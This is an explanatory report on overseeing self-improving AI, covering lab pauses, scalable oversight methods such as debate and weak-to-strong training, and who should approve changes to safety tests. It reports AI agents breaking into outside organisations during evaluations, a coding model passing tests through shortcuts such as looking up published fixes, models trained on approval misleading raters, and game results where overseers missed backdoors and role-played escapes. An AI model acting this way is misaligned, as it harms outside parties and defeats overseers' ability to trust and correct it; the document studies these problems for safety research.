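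METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, computing or data would significantly hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, since its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and Anthropic redacted much of the detail. METR did not list human review in its summary of the bottlenecks it considered, so the study leaves open whether review could become one.

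### What the 2026 pauses cost

People can also stop the work, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for part of theirs in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI later paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also breached outside organisations during evaluations, halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

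In September, after another incident, OpenAI announced a broader pause that covered training, evaluation and any use of tools by its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

Neither company has published an estimate of the capability it lost. If all progress at a company stopped for two weeks and then continued at the same rate, the company would reach each later level of capability two weeks late. If it had been working at twice its old pace, it would lose as much progress in those two weeks as it once made in four. The real loss could be smaller if researchers carried on with other work, or larger if the interruption spoiled a long training run or left expensive computers idle.

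Anthropic's pause did not stop it from finishing new models. The Indian Express reports that the company completed training runs for two unreleased models between August and October. The models might have been ready earlier, or performed better, without the pause. To find out, Anthropic would have to compare its planned dates and scores with the actual ones.

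## Why is oversight harder in fields people understand poorly, and how far does AI assistance help?

More time for review helps only if reviewers can tell a good change from a bad one, and how well they can do this depends on the field. Almost anyone can check a sum, but experts can study a long-term strategy for weeks and still disagree about whether it is good. A self-improving system may need supervision on both kinds of work, and success at supervising one is only weak evidence that supervision will succeed on the other.

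AI may be able to help people supervise AI work that they could not judge unaided. Methods meant to allow such supervision are called scalable oversight. Researchers have tested several of them, mostly on questions whose answers they already knew.

### Four kinds of checking

| How people find out whether the work is right | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A machine checks it | A proof in a formal language | The formal statement may not match what people meant |
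| Experts check it, with effort | An ordinary written proof, or a research paper | Experts are scarce, slow and sometimes wrong |
| They wait for the outcome | A business strategy, or a forecast for 2035 | The system may change many times before the result arrives |
| They have no agreed way to find out | A philosophical argument, or an overall plan for making AI safe | A persuasive answer may win approval without being right |

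A single change can need four kinds of evaluation. Suppose a coding agent rewrites its own planning tool. A computer can run the tests, and an experienced engineer can judge in an afternoon whether the code is sound. It will take many more versions to learn whether the change helps the agent's successors. People may never agree whether the gain justifies a slightly higher risk of losing control of the system.

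Late results are a particular problem when the system keeps changing. If a new version replaces the old one every week and a result takes a year to arrive, the result describes a system 52 versions out of date. In a 2025 essay on automating AI safety research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds that distant outcomes are hard to train on because they take a long time to collect and there are few of them.

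Users respond sooner, but their responses can be hard to interpret. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a study of how to grade coding agents, used an AI model to classify software engineers' responses to a coding assistant. Excluding the engineers' initial requests, 76.6% of the responses were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. An engineer who moves on to the next task may be satisfied or may not have found a bug yet.

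### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that they cover 372 families of related results, including solutions to hundreds of open questions. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If one expert needed a working week to check each family, checking them all would take that expert more than seven years.

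OpenAI also released versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People still have to check the others. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI acknowledges that some results without a Lean version could contain errors and has promised to publish corrections.

Even when Lean accepts a proof, people have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. The twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose a model formalizes it as "for every number n, there are primes p and q, both larger than n, that differ by at most 2." This looks right, but it allows p and q to be the same prime, so it follows at once from the ancient result that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept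 the proof, but the proof would establish nothing about twin primes.

Checking a statement and its definitions is usually much less work than checking a long proof, so formal proofs still save experts a lot of time. But someone other than the model should check the statement and definitions. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which accompanied a smaller release in August, explains that people prepared the manuscripts with help from the model that had found the results, and that the model then formalised each argument. A model that misunderstood a problem could repeat the misunderstanding in its formal statement, much as similar AI judges can miss the same faults.

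### Why passing the tests is not enough

Most programs come with tests instead of proofs, and the tests may not match what the user asked for. The Qwen Team built an AI judge to find such mismatches. On tasks labelled by people, different versions of the judge had F1 scores of 91–95% for deciding whether the instructions were clear, but only 75–81% for deciding whether the tests matched them. (F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms.) The judge did best on the second question when the researchers gave it a correct solution, which they can't do when the answer is unknown.

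Tests also can't show how an agent arrived at its solution. Without monitoring, one Qwen model passed the tests on an average of 68.8% of tasks across three coding benchmarks. On 28.6% of all tasks, it passed after using a suspicious shortcut, such as looking up the published fix. After training with a monitor that penalised these shortcuts, the model passed 61.1% of tasks overall, but its passes without a detected shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5% of tasks.

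The model seems to have become much better at solving the tasks honestly, although the pass rate alone would suggest that monitoring had lowered its capability by nearly 8 points. The size of the gain is uncertain because the same monitor determined which passes counted as honest, so any shortcut it missed would count as a real solution. An AI reviewer also had to keep looking for new shortcuts during training. *The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed way of rewarding a model stays effective as the model becomes more capable.

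The paper argues that a good check must be practical to use at scale, reflect what people want, and be hard to game. Most existing checks have only two of these properties. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to game, but they cover only a small part of what users want. AI judges can cover more, but a model can learn to exploit them. The paper describes expert review as accurate and hard to game but too slow to use at scale.

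### How reliable are expert judges?

Even experts can be unreliable when they review AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

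Mathematicians agree more often, but they need time and the right specialists. In February 2026, OpenAI attempted the ten research-level problems in a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

Kirgis and colleagues tried to find better judges for AI-run research. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave them to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on its language model, and separate computing credits for experiments. The papers' original authors, who had worked on the same questions for months, reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

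The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had abandoned promising ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, then presented the weak negative results as important findings. A second attempt at one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, failed in much the same way.

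Over dozens of rounds, the agents' own AI reviewers never recommended accepting either paper, and they raised many of the same problems as the researchers. This is encouraging for AI-assisted review, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts. To test whether the AI reviewers could recognise good work, the researchers would also have to give them good papers.

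The experiment has other limits. The researchers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. This kind of review takes so much expert time that they could study only two papers. If a self-improving system produced dozens of research projects a week, there would soon be too few suitable reviewers.

Experts and other judges may also become less reliable as AI systems learn what wins their approval. In 2024, a team led by Jiaxin Wen trained language models on human approval and found that people then approved wrong answers more often. The models had become more convincing but not more accurate. Those models are now old, but the incentive to be convincing remains wherever human approval determines the reward.

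### Why conceptual research is harder to judge

Some of the research meant to make AI safe may be among the hardest work to supervise. Carlsmith calls such work alignment research and divides it by how people evaluate it. Some of it aims to improve a score, such as how rarely a model deceives its users. Some resembles ordinary science, in which researchers can settle a disagreement about one experiment by running another. The rest is conceptual, and includes deciding which dangers to plan for and whether the evidence adds up to a good argument that a system is safe.

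In conceptual research, people can think and argue, but they don't see the answer afterwards. Carlsmith notes that physicists and biologists have often reached a consensus, while philosophers and people in political debates have disagreed about some questions for centuries. He thinks human judgment provides some information about conceptual work, but much less than experiments or formal proofs provide in other fields.

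One objection is that human researchers already judge one another's conceptual work. If people could solve the alignment problem without AI, they would have to be able to recognise a solution. Carlsmith replies that researchers judge a colleague's work partly by evidence about how it was produced, including whether the colleague was honestly trying to get the right answer. That evidence is harder to get for an AI system, so the work itself has to be easier to evaluate.

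Carlsmith is still fairly optimistic, because he thinks progress in experimental research can make conceptual research easier to supervise. Developers could first automate experimental work, which people can evaluate better. They could then use many AI researchers to test oversight methods, study what happens inside AI models, and find out when good behaviour in one field carries over to another. The resulting tools could help people judge conceptual work. He also suspects that building an AI researcher as good as the best human experts won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

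This plan depends on whether lessons from experimental fields carry over to conceptual ones. Carlsmith acknowledges that oversight is harder to test in fields such as philosophy, which have fewer known answers to test it against. If a method worked on physics and biology, deciding whether that was good evidence about philosophy would itself be partly a conceptual judgment. Bowkis and colleagues, who think human judgment on such "fuzzy" tasks is systematically flawed, would presumably be less confident in that judgment.

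AI companies also have a commercial reason to work on the problem, since customers want help with business strategy and product design, which are hard to evaluate too. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this but worries that the solutions may arrive too late. The plan would also be much harder to carry out if the AIs doing the research were sabotaging it.

### Training a strong model on weak labels

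Weak-to-strong training relies on a model learning to perform better than its supervisor. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI proposed an experiment to test this, using a weak AI model in place of human supervisors. They have the weak model label a set of questions, which it does with some mistakes, and train a stronger model on those labels. For comparison, they train a copy of the stronger model on correct labels.

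The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

(result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the weak model's accuracy, "result" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak labels, and "ceiling" is its accuracy after training on correct labels. If these are 60%, 70% and 80%, the strong model has recovered (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5 of the gap. In the study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, AI agents raised this score to 0.97.

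Suppose the weak model judges whether answers are correct, but accepts any long answer it doesn't understand. The strong model might beat its teacher by learning to recognise correct answers, because that explains most of the labels and it already knows a lot about the subject. But it might instead learn to predict the labels exactly, including the weak model's mistakes on long answers, in which case it would score 60% again and recover none of the gap.

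A high score can also be misleading if the gap is small. If the weak model scores 78% and the ceiling is 80%, one percentage point of noise changes the result by 0.5. The formula also needs correct labels, so researchers can't calculate it for questions that nobody can answer.

Success with a weak model's labels may not carry over to human labels. Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, so they may be better at predicting human mistakes than a small model's. In that case, training on human labels could teach a strong model to reproduce the human mistakes.

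### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides which is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a large change to a program. A second AI claims that one function returns the wrong value. As the two AIs argue, the disagreement narrows to how a software library behaves, and then to which version is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

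Experiments have given mixed results. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with weaker language models judging stronger ones. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, conclude from this and other studies that debate helps mainly when the debaters know something the judge does not. In a reading test, for example, the debaters might have a text that the judge hasn't seen. Quoting the right passage could settle the question, but would help less if the judge had the whole text but couldn't understand it.

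Debate can also fail if an argument contains a mistake that neither side can find. For example, a dishonest debater, Alice, might claim that a very large number N is prime when it is the product of two primes. A standard test quickly shows that N isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Alice divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of N into 100 ranges and claims that each range contains no factors. Her opponent, Bob, knows that one of these claims is false but not which one. If he has to choose one to challenge, he has a 99% chance of choosing a true claim and losing.

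Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this with a prover–estimator debate. Alice still divides her argument into smaller claims, but Bob only estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She divides that claim again, and the debate continues until the question is simple enough for a person to answer. Alice gains points if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and more if the error is larger.

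In the example, Bob can say that exactly one of the 100 claims is false and that each has a 1% chance of being the false one, which is enough to reject Alice's conclusion. To beat him, Alice would have to find a range where his estimate is badly wrong, but she doesn't know where the factor is either.

The method needs two assumptions to ensure that Alice can win when she is right. The first, provability, is that an available AI can correctly answer every smaller question in her argument. The second, stability, is that small doubts about individual claims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each claim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most probability ρε of being wrong, for some fairly small ρ.

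Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, and Alice concludes that more than half of them do. If two of the eight are wrong and nobody knows which, each has a 25% chance of being wrong. But Alice's conclusion is certainly wrong, because only six of the 12 studies, exactly half, still support the drug. So ρ is 4. If one unknown step is wrong in an argument whose 100 steps all have to be right, each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, but the argument certainly fails, so ρ is 100.

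If Alice's argument is wrong, an honest Bob can still win on average, even without stability. The method therefore protects people from false arguments, but it rejects some true ones that depend on many delicate steps. The resulting loss of capability could be large in fields where the best arguments are long and fragile.

The guarantees may also be hard to use in training. With d levels of smaller claims, the proof guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, this is 1/4,096, while the last round alone can be worth up to 1 point, so training would have to detect a very small advantage. The bound on Bob's computing also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims at each level, which is 64 for two claims and more than a billion for ten.

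These theoretical results assume that the person answers the final question correctly. That is reasonable when the question is which version of a library is installed, but nobody has shown that philosophical arguments can be divided into questions that people answer as reliably. Even the mathematics was hard to check. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong, and three of the current authors found and fixed the error.

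### What happens as the capability gap widens?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker language models can supervise stronger ones in four games. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

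Each model had a general rating based on how often people preferred its answers to another model's. A gap of 400 points means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 10 times out of 11. The researchers gave every model a separate rating for each role in each game, then estimated how these ratings depended on its general rating.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
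|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. Success rates generally fell further as the gap widened.

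Still, some of the changes in ratings were encouraging. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because the backdoors were harder to spot. Developers may therefore be able to design tasks on which extra capability helps the overseer more than the system it supervises.

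The estimates in the table already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. This can help only if every step succeeds. Suppose a model's rating as overseer or attacker rises by one point for each point of general rating, and neither role has an advantage. Oversight across a 400-point gap then succeeds 9% of the time in a single step. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed only 6% of the time. But if the game gives the overseer a 600-point advantage, a single step across the same 400-point gap succeeds 76% of the time and two steps succeed 83% of the time. Nested oversight can therefore increase an advantage the overseer already has, but it can't compensate for a game that favours the attacker.

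If a single failure of oversight would mean permanent loss of control, the risk grows with each round. Even if each round independently has a 99% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed falls to about 50% after 69 rounds. A self-improving system could complete that many rounds in one run.

The percentages in the table are better evidence of how the results depend on the task and the gap than of the chance of success at any real AI company. The models are now outdated, and they were following instructions to misbehave in simple games. The overseers lacked most of the logs, tests and restrictions that a company could use, and role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out.

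### Can people and AI catch each other's mistakes?

A person who is no more accurate than an AI can still be a useful overseer if they make different mistakes. Shi and colleagues tested this on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Raters judged, for example, whether a plan was dangerous or whether an AI model was being deceptive. The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people recruited online, and usually took the most common answer among three raters as the human answer.

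People working without AI were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. For every 1,000 questions, the results were roughly as follows:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 498 | 127 |
| People wrong | 155 | 220 |

Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be right on 78.0% of the questions. On questions held back for testing, combining people with either Sonnet or Gemini in this ideal way would give a higher score than combining the two models in the same way. People therefore correctly answered more of the questions each model got wrong than the other model did, perhaps because the models shared more blind spots.

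In practice, it was hard to know whether to believe the person or the AI. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human-AI pairings. Even when they picked the rule for choosing between the two that did best on the test for each combination, the results were on average 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two alone.

Showing people the AI's suggestions didn't solve the problem. In one arrangement, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short explanation. Their overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong by itself fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Out of every 1,000 questions, they corrected about 71 of Sonnet's mistakes, down from 127.

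In the other arrangement, Gemini divided each question into smaller tasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. The raters' overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but their accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The assistance made them more accurate mainly where Gemini was already right, and less useful as a check on it. A manager who tracked only overall accuracy would have missed this problem.

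Raters' accuracy in judging detailed unsafe plans also fell, from 89.7% without assistance to 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's.

These comparisons don't prove that the assistance caused the changes, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to conditions. The raters also weren't experts in the fields they were judging. Assistance helped a great deal on some tasks. For example, both arrangements raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is fair to treat groups of people differently.

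Better designs might preserve more of people's independent judgment. Shi and colleagues cite research in which people relied on AI more appropriately when it showed them evidence without its own verdict. They also suggest asking people for their judgment before showing them the AI's. For a self-improving system, a reviewer would examine a change and record a verdict before reading the agent's explanation of why the change is safe.

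### Do overseers lose skill when they delegate?

Many people worry that reviewers who delegate more work to AI will gradually lose the ability to check it, which is plausible because people need practice to keep most skills. The experiment by Shi and colleagues measured reliance on AI while it was available, but not whether people became less able to work without it. Within each dataset, different people worked with and without assistance, and nobody tested the assisted group again after taking the AI away.

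Shi and colleagues also describe older research on automation, which found that operators sometimes follow an automated recommendation even when their own judgment was correct, and that people under a heavy workload monitor a machine less carefully when they trust it most. These findings are good reason to expect mistakes, but both problems could disappear once the person has to work without the machine.

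To test whether using AI makes reviewers less skilled, a company could randomly assign them to work with or without it for six months, then ask both groups to find planted faults unaided. Suppose both groups find 60% of the faults at the start. If the AI users find 55% at the end, they have lost skill. If they still find 60% while the others improve to 65%, they have missed out on practice but haven't become worse. The AI users might even improve more than the others if the AI explains faults they would have overlooked.

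Reviewers of self-improving systems could also keep all their skills and still fall behind, as code they have never read replaces the code they understood. Regular unaided reviews with planted faults would reveal both this problem and any loss of skill, though a company in a hurry may not want to spend the time. If these problems are real, the time saved by delegation overstates its benefit, as it does when lost practice breaks Overman and Bayati's guarantee.

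### Why researchers test oversight on known answers

Researchers can measure how often an overseer is wrong only if they know the right answers. Shi and colleagues accepted a dataset only if at least 90% of its labels were accurate. Engels and colleagues used games with a winner and questions with an answer key. Weak-to-strong experiments need correct labels to calculate the performance ceiling.

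This makes the experiments possible, but it leaves out the questions on which people most need help. An overseer who is right about 90% of factual questions might be right about far fewer questions of long-term strategy, and no one would have an answer key to check against. Agreement between overseers isn't a good substitute, because they may make the same mistake.

Researchers can get closer to the difficult cases by using questions whose answers they know but the overseer doesn't. Kirgis and colleagues did something similar by choosing research questions that the original authors had already studied. Researchers could also take scientific disputes that experiments later settled, give an AI and its overseer only the evidence available at the time, and see whether the overseer reaches the right conclusion. The AI's training data would have to exclude any information about how the dispute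 ended, which is difficult to ensure when that data includes much of the internet.

Forecasts avoid this difficulty because nobody knows the answer yet, but researchers have to wait for the result. Such a test would also include only questions that evidence eventually settled. Overseers might do worse on questions that have stayed open for centuries, which may still be open partly because people are bad at judging the arguments.

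## Who should have the authority to design and change the oversight loop?

Even if an AI system writes better tests than people do, it doesn't follow that it should decide which tests to use. An expert witness may understand the evidence better than the judge, but the judge still decides the case, because the witness may be biased in ways the court can't see and someone has to be accountable for the verdict.

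A long record of good work could justify giving an AI system more authority, but such records come mostly from questions with known answers.

For now, people formally hold the authority to design and change the oversight loop. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that companies have automated significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

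### How much should people hand over?

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, researchers at Meta, propose building AI that works well with researchers instead of replacing them. They want people to stay involved in every stage of AI research. People and AI would choose problems, build benchmarks and develop safety methods together, and each would make the other more capable.

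They expect this to be faster than autonomous self-improvement because AI can't yet do all the research alone, and because people and AI are good at different things. They also expect it to be safer because people could redirect the work at each step.

The paper reports no experiments, and its claim about speed depends on AI's present weaknesses. Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas. Once AI can do a step faster alone, involving people slows it down, and a company has to choose between speed and safety. Weston and Foerster want people to remain a necessary part of all decision-making, but they would then have to defend this on grounds of safety alone.

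The Red Queen Gödel Machine proposes that evaluation itself advance automatically. Iacob and colleagues believe AI systems need this to exceed what static evaluation can achieve, and their largest gains came in paper writing, which has no automatic test. People would still supply the anchor and the scoring software, but the anchors used so far don't test whether a change is safe. Iacob and colleagues don't claim they do, and they describe their automated reviewers as a safeguard for peer review, not a replacement for it.

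Zhang and colleagues, who built Hyperagents, see the central problem as how much to trust self-improving systems, for example by letting them make decisions without continuous human verification. They want to balance this trust against benefits such as faster scientific discovery, and think the right amount depends partly on how transparent and controllable the systems are. They kept the evaluation fixed in their experiments, but describe letting the system modify it as a promising direction for future work.

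Treating trust as a matter of degree is realistic, because companies already delegate some tasks and not others. But it doesn't settle who decides when a system has earned more trust. If earlier versions of the system helped write the tests and logs used to make that decision, the system has influenced the evidence for trusting it more.

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional in a personal capacity, distinguishes between two kinds of recursion. In "weak recursion", people use a technology to make more and better versions of it, as railways carried the materials for new railways. In "strong recursion", a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. Ball thinks weak recursion has been common in history and is happening in AI now, while strong recursion has never happened. He opposes handing control to AI and supports laws to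 prevent it, but he also opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI. Companies need AI to monitor agents, find security flaws and study alignment, so a ban could make AI less safe.

Ball's distinction is less useful if companies cross the line gradually, as they may. He argues that Anthropic's progress is weak recursion because he suspects that people usually specify the tasks its models do. But a person can specify "fix this bug", "make the agent more reliable" or "build a better model", and the last leaves nearly every decision to the AI.

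Anthony Aguirre, of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, opposes building autonomously self-improving AI at all. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer doesn't go that far, but in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) he gives a strong reason for holding back: people don't yet agree on what they would be preparing for. In October 2026, he joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. Its suggestions ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to ensuring that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

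Conitzer thinks some members imagined a more powerful version of today's AI, others an AI that runs factories and robots, and others an AI that thinks in ways people could not follow. In that last case, asking people for feedback might be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

Conitzer also doubts that companies can avoid the problem by automating all alignment research. If they did, building the automated researcher would be the last alignment work people did, so they would have to get it right without understanding the dangers it was meant to handle. His argument applies only to full automation, and he welcomes some help from AI.

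The main difficulty with refusing to build such systems is enforcement. A ban has to distinguish self-improvement from ordinary AI-assisted research, someone has to inspect companies to find violations, and other countries may keep building these systems.

### One case: replacing a safety test

Dividing authority into separate powers makes these positions easier to compare. Suppose a company runs a safety test on every new version of its coding agent. The test puts the agent in 200 situations where it could switch off a log or leave its sandbox, and takes six hours. An AI system writes a replacement that takes ten minutes. The two tests gave the same result on 97 of the last 100 versions.

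Agreement with the old test on 97 of 100 versions is weak evidence that the new test is reliable. The old test rejected only five versions, so a test that accepted everything would have agreed with it on 95. If all three disagreements are versions that only the old test rejected, the new test misses three of the five unsafe versions.

The company could divide the decision like this:

| Power | Who holds it | What an AI system may do |
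|---|---|---|
| Propose a new test | Anyone, including the AI system | Write the test and report its results |
| Approve it | A named person outside the team that wants faster releases | Gather evidence for and against |
| Veto it | Someone who does not report to the approver, such as an outside evaluator | Block a change, but not lift a human veto |
| Reverse it | Any of several named people, immediately | Restore the old test, but not the new one |

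A proposal changes nothing by itself, so letting AI make proposals is fairly safe. However, the company should limit how often the system can try again. If reviewers wrongly approve 1% of bad proposals, they have an 87% chance of approving at least one bad proposal out of 200. The company also needs to know where each proposal came from. Sarma and colleagues warn that research agents have insider-level access to a company's code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised an agent could subtly influence later systems.

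Before approving the new test, the named person needs evidence from a check that the AI system could not have prepared for. People could plant 60 new faults in copies of the agent and see how many the test catches. If it catches all 60, it probably misses fewer than 5% of faults like these, because a test that missed 5% would catch all 60 only about one time in 20. The result covers only the kinds of fault that people thought to plant.

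The approver also has to make a real decision. Conitzer worries that people will stop understanding what is happening but let the process continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges already tend to defer to such simple systems, people will find it much harder to resist a superhuman AI's argument about its successor. One protection is to keep the old test by default, so that the approver can refuse a change without finding the flaw in the AI's argument.

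Giving a second person a veto makes mistaken approvals rarer but also blocks more good changes. Suppose each reviewer would approve 10% of bad changes and 80% of good ones. If their mistakes are independent, requiring both to approve lowers the approval rate from 10% to 1% for bad changes and from 80% to 64% for good ones.

Requiring more than one approval is probably worthwhile for replacing a safety test. Rejecting a good replacement loses nearly six hours per version, while accepting a bad one could let an unsafe version write its successors. A mistake in a new set of practice tasks would mostly waste computing time, so one approval, or none, might be enough.

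An AI system could also hold a veto, but it shouldn't hold the only one. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, identifies a gap in research on using AI to supervise AI. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write there that the alignment of overseer AIs "is itself unverified", and that the problem is growing as companies increasingly use AI internally for safety oversight. They add that delegating oversight can erode a company's understanding of its own safety process.

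An unverified overseer does less harm if it can only block changes. Bengio and colleagues describe research on a non-agentic AI, which makes estimates but doesn't pursue its own goals. It would reject an action that was too likely to violate the safety rules under any plausible reading of them. If such a system is too strict, the company loses time, and if it lets a bad change through, human reviewers can still catch it, provided they haven't started to rely on the system.

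Suppose the company finds a flaw in the new test after three weeks, when it has kept 20 more versions. To reverse the change, it has to restore the old test, go back to the last version that passed it, and run it on the 20 later ones, which takes 120 hours. It also has to check any tools or monitoring software that those later versions wrote. Some effects can't be reversed, such as the public release of a model's weights. The harder a change is to reverse, the more approval it should need beforehand.

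### Who could hold these powers?

Developers, outside evaluators and governments each have different strengths.

| | Knowledge | Independence | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can see the code, logs and unreleased models | Weak, since it gains from faster progress | Hours or days | To its owners, and to the public mainly through its own reports |
| Outside evaluator | Depends on what the developer shares | Stronger, unless the developer pays it or can end its access | Often weeks or months, but faster if it works inside the company | Mainly through its reputation, unless a law or contract adds duties |
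| Government | Usually less expert, but can compel disclosure | Independent of the company's profits, but open to lobbying | Slow to pass laws, but an agency with emergency powers could act quickly | To courts and voters |

No row is strong in every column, which is a reason to split the powers. The developer knows enough to propose and approve changes, but someone who doesn't profit from its decisions needs to check them.

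### What company policies can promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will manage the risks of more capable models. It used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of the change, quotes Anthropic's reason for it, which is that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Anthropic still commits to holding back when it is in the lead.

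Whether this reasoning is right depends on how a pause affects competitors. Suppose a careful company's work carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, its rivals' work carries a 15% risk, and the two are independent. If everyone continues, the total risk is

1 − (0.90 × 0.85) = 23.5%

If only the careful company pauses and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 15%. The pause makes the world less safe only if it raises the rivals' risk above 23.5%, for example because a reckless company takes the lead or the careful one loses its influence over industry standards. That could happen, but a company that profits from continuing is not well placed to judge whether it will.

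A joint pause would reduce the risk further, but each company would need to know that the others had stopped. Bengio and colleagues describe computer chips that could produce trustworthy records of who is running what, where and at what scale, without revealing trade secrets. Engineers still have to make such mechanisms efficient and build them into existing data centres.

Version 3.0 also replaces fixed safety levels with a requirement for a strong argument that a model is safe. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and maintain a roadmap of its safety plans. Its executives, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the board, can block major capability advances at certain points. Version 3.0 requires outside review of the risk reports only in certain circumstances.

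Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic both makes the argument and decides whether it is good enough, and can change the policy at any time. The company holds all four powers from the worked case and also controls the rule for changing the rules. The defence is that nobody yet knows which capabilities will be dangerous, so rigid commitments could target the wrong ones. Mowshowitz has some sympathy with this, but thinks it is a bad sign if a company can't name any limit in advance.

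The policy may soon be tested. According to Ball, Anthropic told prospective investors in an autumn filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

OpenAI has proposed safety cases for training. Most safety cases support a decision to release or use a finished model, but a self-improving system can do harm before then, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. A safety case for training would be better timed, but the company would still be making the argument about its own work, so the safety case's value would depend on who could reject it.

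### What outside evaluators add

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's review of that argument in May shows what outsiders can find. Besides criticizing the staff survey, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one, and that the argument left out the danger of AI greatly accelerating research before it could automate all of it.

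METR concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate and that, on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. But it accepted that the risk was very low based on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field of research.

This kind of evidence may not exist for a self-improving system that a company uses only internally. If nobody outside the company has used the system, a lack of public reports means very little. METR also had no power to stop anything. Anthropic had already released the model, and METR could only publish its findings and recommend better surveys. In METR's later study of Anthropic's research speed, the company redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

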